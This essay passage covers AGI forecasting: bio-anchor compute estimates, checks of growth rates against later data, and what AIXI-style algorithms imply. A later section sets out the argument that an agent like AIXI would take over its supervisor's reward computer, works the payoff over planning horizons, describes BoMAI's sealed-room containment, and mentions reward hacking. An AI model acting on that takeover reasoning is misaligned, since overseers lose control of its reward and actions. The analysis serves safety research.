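The most informative result on ARC-AGI-3 would be a score near 100%, either with the standard software or with one set of context-management features that works equally well on tasks its designers had not considered. A high score that disappears when the features change would suggest that engineers had supplied part of the ability.

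Byrnes's claim about computation would be strongly supported by a learner that starts with random parameters, runs on a few chips and picks up new games or a new language about as quickly as a child does, even if it knew far less than a language model. The absence of such a learner so far is weaker evidence against the claim, because Byrnes expects one to look unimpressive until shortly before it works.

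## What an unaffordable algorithm can tell a forecaster

An algorithm that would produce AGI but needs more computation than anyone has might lead a forecaster to conclude that AGI is possible, that the computation needed to produce it has an upper limit, that it will arrive by a certain date, or that it will have a certain design. These conclusions need different evidence, and AIXItl and simulated evolution do not support them equally well.

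### Possibility and an upper limit

AIXItl provides no evidence that AGI is possible. Hutter's theorem compares it with the best program that fits within its limits and can justify its own estimates. The theorem would still hold if every such program were stupid, and AIXItl would then be stupid too. A forecaster needs other evidence that an intelligent program exists before treating AIXItl as a way to find it.

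The human brain is that other source, at least for people who accept that a computer could do what a brain does. Simulated evolution also shows that people could produce intelligence without understanding it.

AIXItl implies an upper limit on the computation needed for general intelligence, but even if the shortest adequate program had only 1,000 bits, that limit would be at least 10^301 operations. Nobody could ever carry out that many, so the limit rules out nothing a forecaster was considering. A forecaster can at least compare the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP with a budget.

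It is less firm than it looks. Ahuja and Schmidt note that critics of the anchor confuse the computation that evolution used with the computation a developer would need to evolve intelligence in a simulated world. The estimates they collected, including their own, range from 2 × 10^40 FLOP to 10^60, which is one blogger's figure for simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom. Cotra defended a weaker claim, that researchers could probably train a transformative model within a few years of trying, using 2020 algorithms and an amount of computation between a human lifetime's and evolution's. This judgement about researchers could be right even if rerunning evolution would take far more than 10^41 FLOP.

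An upper limit can influence a forecast even if nobody uses close to that much compute. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AGI needs between 10^27 and 10^41 FLOP and spreads the probability evenly over those 14 orders of magnitude. The median is then 10^34. If the upper limit rises to 10^45, the median rises to 10^36, which takes about three more years to reach if compute grows fivefold a year. Both medians depend on the forecaster's choice to spread the probability evenly. Yudkowsky argues that an estimate based on evolution is predictably too high, because the method appeals only to someone who has no idea how to design a mind, and people keep learning. That is a good reason to put more of the probability at the lower end, but it doesn't establish how much more.

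### From anchors to dates

Cotra wrote her report for Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. The foundation wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the report. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and when a developer could afford it. She answered the first question by weighting six comparisons with biology.

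| Anchor | What it compares training with | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A network that does as much computation as a brain, with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
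| Long horizon | As for the short horizon, with feedback within 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. This is almost immediate for a network that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a company. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

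For the second question she projected three trends, which Epoch AI summarises:

1. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a cap that depends on the anchor.
2. The price of computation halves every two and a half years, until it is about a million times lower.
3. After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

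Together these give the computation a developer can afford in any year. The probability of transformative AI by that year is the share of the weighted estimates that fall below that amount. If developers can afford the equivalent of 10^34 FLOP, for example, the share includes most of the short-horizon anchor's 15%, a bit less than half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30%, and almost none of the evolution anchor's 10%. The model gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

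The evolution anchor had little effect on that date. If it contributed nothing before 2050, removing it and scaling up the other weights would raise the probability before 2050 from 47% to 52% and bring the median forward by about three years. Marius Hobbhahn, who thinks evolutionary algorithms are too inefficient for the anchor to deserve 10%, cut its weight to 3%, which would change the forecast even less. Removing the anchor could raise the probability for 2100 to 87%, if none of its weight had counted by then, or lower it to 76%, if all of it had.

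The anchor matters more to people who treat it as a guarantee. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, wrote that if AI models kept growing at the rates in the report, developers could probably afford even its extreme milestones this century, and he pointed to the long-horizon and evolution anchors. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* calls this conclusion inaccurate.

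Cotra caps the fall in the price of computation at a factor of a million and spending at one per cent of American GDP. In 2019 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so at a millionth of the price it would buy 10^23. One per cent of today's GDP is about 300 billion dollars, which would buy 3 × 10^34 FLOP, or 3 × 10^35 if the economy were ten times larger. So even in Cotra's model, nobody pays for 10^41 actual operations, and better algorithms would have to provide the remaining factor of about 300,000.

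### Growth assumptions and knowledge

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model restates the assumption that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper and denser chips, will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, developers will eventually have enough for any method, including a simulation of 500 million years of evolution. He also pointed out that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and that she said she had spent less time on this forecast than on any other main part of the model.

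Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that a model can still be useful once one accepts them. This is fair, but a meteor would prevent the forecast from coming true, whereas a small change in a growth rate moves the date by decades. Alexander agrees with the more general criticism that a complicated model can depend on one or two guessed numbers.

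Yudkowsky's objection would apply even if the growth rates were exactly right. He thinks AI developers will use computation so differently from evolution that the amount evolution used is almost no guide to the amount they will need. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The mistake in predicting AGI from power supply is obvious because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, so the same mistake is easier to make there.

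His favourite precedent is a forecast by Moravec. In 1988, Moravec estimated that a brain performs 10^13 operations a second and predicted that computers of that speed would bring human-level AI by about 2010. Tianhe-1A, the fastest computer in November 2010, was 260 times faster than he thought necessary, but nobody knew how to program it to have human-level intelligence.

Yudkowsky says the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Simulated evolution gives an estimate of that requirement for someone who knows almost nothing about building minds. To predict a date, a forecaster also needs to know how quickly the requirement falls as people learn more, and neither simulated evolution nor AIXItl provides that information.

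Defenders of the anchors can reply that progress in AI software has mostly depended on hardware. Ahuja and Schmidt report this argument from Carl Shulman and others, who hold that researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computation soon after they get it. If so, knowledge of algorithms roughly keeps pace with computing power, and a forecaster can largely ignore it. The history of neural networks fits this, since many of the methods that succeeded were decades old and needed faster machines. But that history covers only algorithms that people found, so it would look the same if a much better learner had been runnable since 2010 and nobody had thought of it.

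### The forecast six years later

The growth rates are the part of Cotra's forecast that one can already check. In 2025, John Crox compared her figures, and those in a later model by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data. Alexander reports the results as yearly multiples.

| Yearly growth | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
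| Effective computation | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Effective computation is the product of the other two rows, and the 2.8 is derived from the other expected figures. The 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. About three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from algorithms. Over five years, 3.6-fold growth multiplies effective computation by about 600 and 10.7-fold growth by about 140,000, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of more than 200.

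Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a study of six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019. The last one matched AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that made neural networks popular, with 44 times less computation, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered this rate to about 1.3 because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Alexander thinks she should have raised it instead. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so researchers had already found most of the savings, and there was much more left to gain at the frontier.

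Other estimates vary just as much. Programs for one type of optimisation problem improved by a factor of about 1.9 a year over two decades on the same hardware, and a survey of six fields suggested a range of about 1.3 to 1.9. According to Alexander, the measured pace can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Over ten years, a yearly improvement of 1.3 times cuts the computation needed by a factor of 14, while 3.0 times cuts it by a factor of 59,000. A forecaster who needs the rate for AGI has to choose a task to measure it on, and nobody knows which existing task is similar enough.

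The next table shows how much the growth rate matters. It starts from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and assumes constant growth without any of Cotra's caps, so it is simpler than her model.

| Anchor | Reached at 3.6-fold growth | Reached at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
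| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

The faster rate brings the medium-horizon anchor forward by ten years, compared with about three years for dropping the evolution anchor from Cotra's model. Crox's more careful recalculation used Davidson's model, which added AI's help with AI research and so moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch AI's growth rates, that model gives 2030.

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was good and that one badly estimated parameter ruined the result. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, he says, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. A published reply to Alexander argues that if some of the estimates are meaningless, their cancelling out is no reason to trust the others, and that an anchor consisting mostly of nematodes should have made readers doubt the process that produced all six. It also says that much of the recent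 progress came from letting models compute for longer when they answer, while GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4. Cotra's model did not allow for such a change. Alexander considers it a bend in the trend, too small to count as the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected.

The reply is right that the comparison with Epoch AI's data tests only half of the forecast. It shows that effective computation grew faster than Cotra expected, but the figure of 2030 still relies on estimates of how much computation AGI needs, which nobody can check until somebody builds it. Alexander rules out a horizon of seconds because AI systems already complete tasks that take people hours, without being AGI. But the length of a task is not the same as the horizon. These models trained largely by predicting the next word, which gives feedback almost at once, so their success on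 long tasks is some evidence that training can work with a short horizon.

Yudkowsky's prediction of the date has held up better than his prediction of the mechanism. He expected AGI well before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed early or people would invent something better. No new paradigm has replaced deep learning so far, but many forecasters now give dates in his range. Cotra's model assigned less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical forecast, and by 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

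### Extrapolating to 10^41 FLOP

A forecaster could skip the other anchors and ask when the largest training run will reach 10^41 FLOP. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's run in 2025, that happens in 2045 or 2046. At the 3.6-fold annual growth in Crox's comparison, it happens in about 2051.

This is unbelievable because of the energy required, which a straight-line extrapolation from past training runs doesn't account for. The run would now take 1.7 billion years of the world's electricity. For it to take all the world's electricity for just one year by 2046, chips would have to become 2.8 times as efficient every year for two decades. Landauer's limit would stop that improvement before it was enough.

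Counting better algorithms seems to help. If they improve threefold a year, effective computation grows fifteenfold and passes 10^41 after about 12 years. By then the actual run would use about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, and the algorithms would account for the remaining factor of 600,000. (The electricity would still be a problem. At today's efficiency, that run would need the world's supply for nearly 3,000 years.)

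The threefold improvement in this calculation applies to neural networks trained by gradient descent, and nobody has measured how quickly simulated natural selection improves. An algorithm that does the same work with 600,000 times less computation must leave out nearly everything that evolution did. The forecaster started with the fact that evolution produced intelligence using 10^41 FLOP, and ended up predicting that a different method, which has never produced AGI, will succeed. It may well succeed, but the evidence for that has to come from what trained networks can do.

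A forecaster can't get a date for general intelligence from simulated evolution alone. It requires more computation than the trend in computing power will reach, and any reduction large enough to make it feasible changes the method.

### The cheapest design that works

We can infer even less about what an AGI will look like from algorithms that are impractical to run. Hutter could write AIXI's rule in two lines because he ignored how much computation it would need. A developer will accept a longer program if it runs faster. The simplest program for planning a delivery round tries every order of stops, but firms with many stops use longer programs with shortcuts, because those finish before the vans have to leave.

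For the same reason, AIXI's parts may have no counterparts in a practical system. AIXI predicts what each action would lead to and then plans, but not every capable agent needs a model of the world and a planner. Kim and Lee's AIQI has neither, yet in the long run it comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance.

Some conclusions about AIXI also apply to agents that can run on real computers, because a proof that no agent can do something covers those agents too. For example, Hutter describes two environments in which the first action decides everything and the right choice in one is the wrong choice in the other, so no agent can do well in both. The reassuring results carry over less easily. Solomonoff's limit on prediction errors depends on averaging over all programs, so an agent that considers a narrower class loses that guarantee whenever the class excludes the process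 generating its data.

The most disputed case is AIXI's incentive to seize control of its own reward, which *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) explains with an example. Suppose a supervisor rewards AIXI by pressing keys on a computer. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key somebody presses, and because this is true, it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If AIXI could then take over the computer and keep everyone else away from it, it would, because doing so would bring the maximum reward forever.

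Whether a takeover is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose honest work earns 9 points a day, and a takeover would mean 30 days without reward followed by 10 points a day. The agent would lose 270 points in the first 30 days and then earn one point a day more than it would from honest work, so it would come out ahead only after 300 days. An agent that looks 100 days ahead would keep working.

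Cohen and colleagues use this idea to design BoMAI, a variant of AIXI that works in a sealed room with a human operator and tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, and BoMAI can't affect the outside world before then, so power over the outside world can't increase that episode's reward. When BoMAI expects to learn a lot from exploring, it lets a human mentor choose the actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would and defers to the mentor less and less often. Their proof that it loses any incentive to shape the outside world needs a further assumption, which they tested empirically.

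"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" describes BoMAI as "not remotely tractable" and expresses the hope that it will inform the design of safe agents that are practical to run. The sealed room and the short episodes need no extra computation, so a developer could copy them. The theorems are harder to transfer because they assume that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true description of the whole world. A developer might also refuse the restrictions, since an agent that pursues reward only within the current episode is not much use for running a company.

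The warning may also apply to practical agents, because the argument barely depends on AIXI's unlimited computation. It assumes an agent that understands where its reward comes from, chooses actions for the long-term reward it predicts, and is capable of taking control. A practical agent with those three properties would have the same reason to take control. More training wouldn't necessarily help, because "reward follows the key" predicts better than "reward follows good work" whenever the supervisor makes a mistake.

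The counterargument is that a trained network may lack the second property. AIXI maximises predicted reward by definition. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network after it has acted. A network rewarded for tidying shelves may simply have become good at tidying them. If it never tried to press the key itself, training never strengthened that behaviour, whereas AIXI can work out, without having tried it, that pressing the key would bring reward. People also learn partly from pleasure, but many would refuse an operation that kept them in constant bliss.

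This objection weakens as networks get better at planning. A system that understands computers can also work out what the key does, and training on long tasks may favour systems that choose plans by their expected score. Programs have already found many unintended ways to score highly. Cohen and colleagues mention a collection of such cases but admit that a reader could blame each one on a careless designer.

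MC-AIXI-CTW maximises predicted reward just as AIXI does, but it avoids this problem because its context trees look back only a few moves and could hardly represent a supervisor at a keyboard. A language model trained with rewards is nearly the opposite case, since it can represent a keyboard but may not be trying to maximise anything. The warning therefore applies clearly to capable agents that choose their actions by predicted long-term reward. Theorems about AIXI cannot establish what training has made a network pursue, so researchers have to find that out by other means.

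### Questions for a proposed algorithm

A forecaster can ask the same questions about any proposed route to AGI. The table applies them to a version of Clune's AI-generating algorithm with 1,000 generations of 1,000 learners. Each learner performs 10^24 FLOP, as much as a human brain in 30 years. This size is an assumption chosen to give definite numbers.

| Question | Answer for this example |
|---|---|
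| What is the evidence that it would work? | Evolution worked once, at a far larger scale |
| How much computation does the whole search take? | 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times Grok 4's training run |
| Does that include the learners' world? | No, but a copy of Minecraft for each learner would add only 0.05% |
| How much energy does it take? | About six days of the world's electricity with today's chips |
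| How does better hardware change the cost? | It falls in proportion, if 1,000 generations are enough |
| Which steps have to wait for earlier ones? | Each generation has to wait for the one before |
| What must people supply? | A starting network, a way to generate environments and a test of general intelligence |
| What has a smaller version achieved? | DiscoRL found a competitive learning rule for games, within a framework that people wrote |

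At fivefold growth, the largest training run would reach 10^30 FLOP in about 2030, so the computation alone looks encouraging. But at the speed of AlphaStar's training, each lifetime would take 140 days, and 1,000 generations would take about 380 years. If a one-hour test could replace each lifetime, the 1,000 generations would take six weeks. To predict when this proposal could be carried out, a forecaster would need to know whether such a test exists, which the trend in computation doesn't show.
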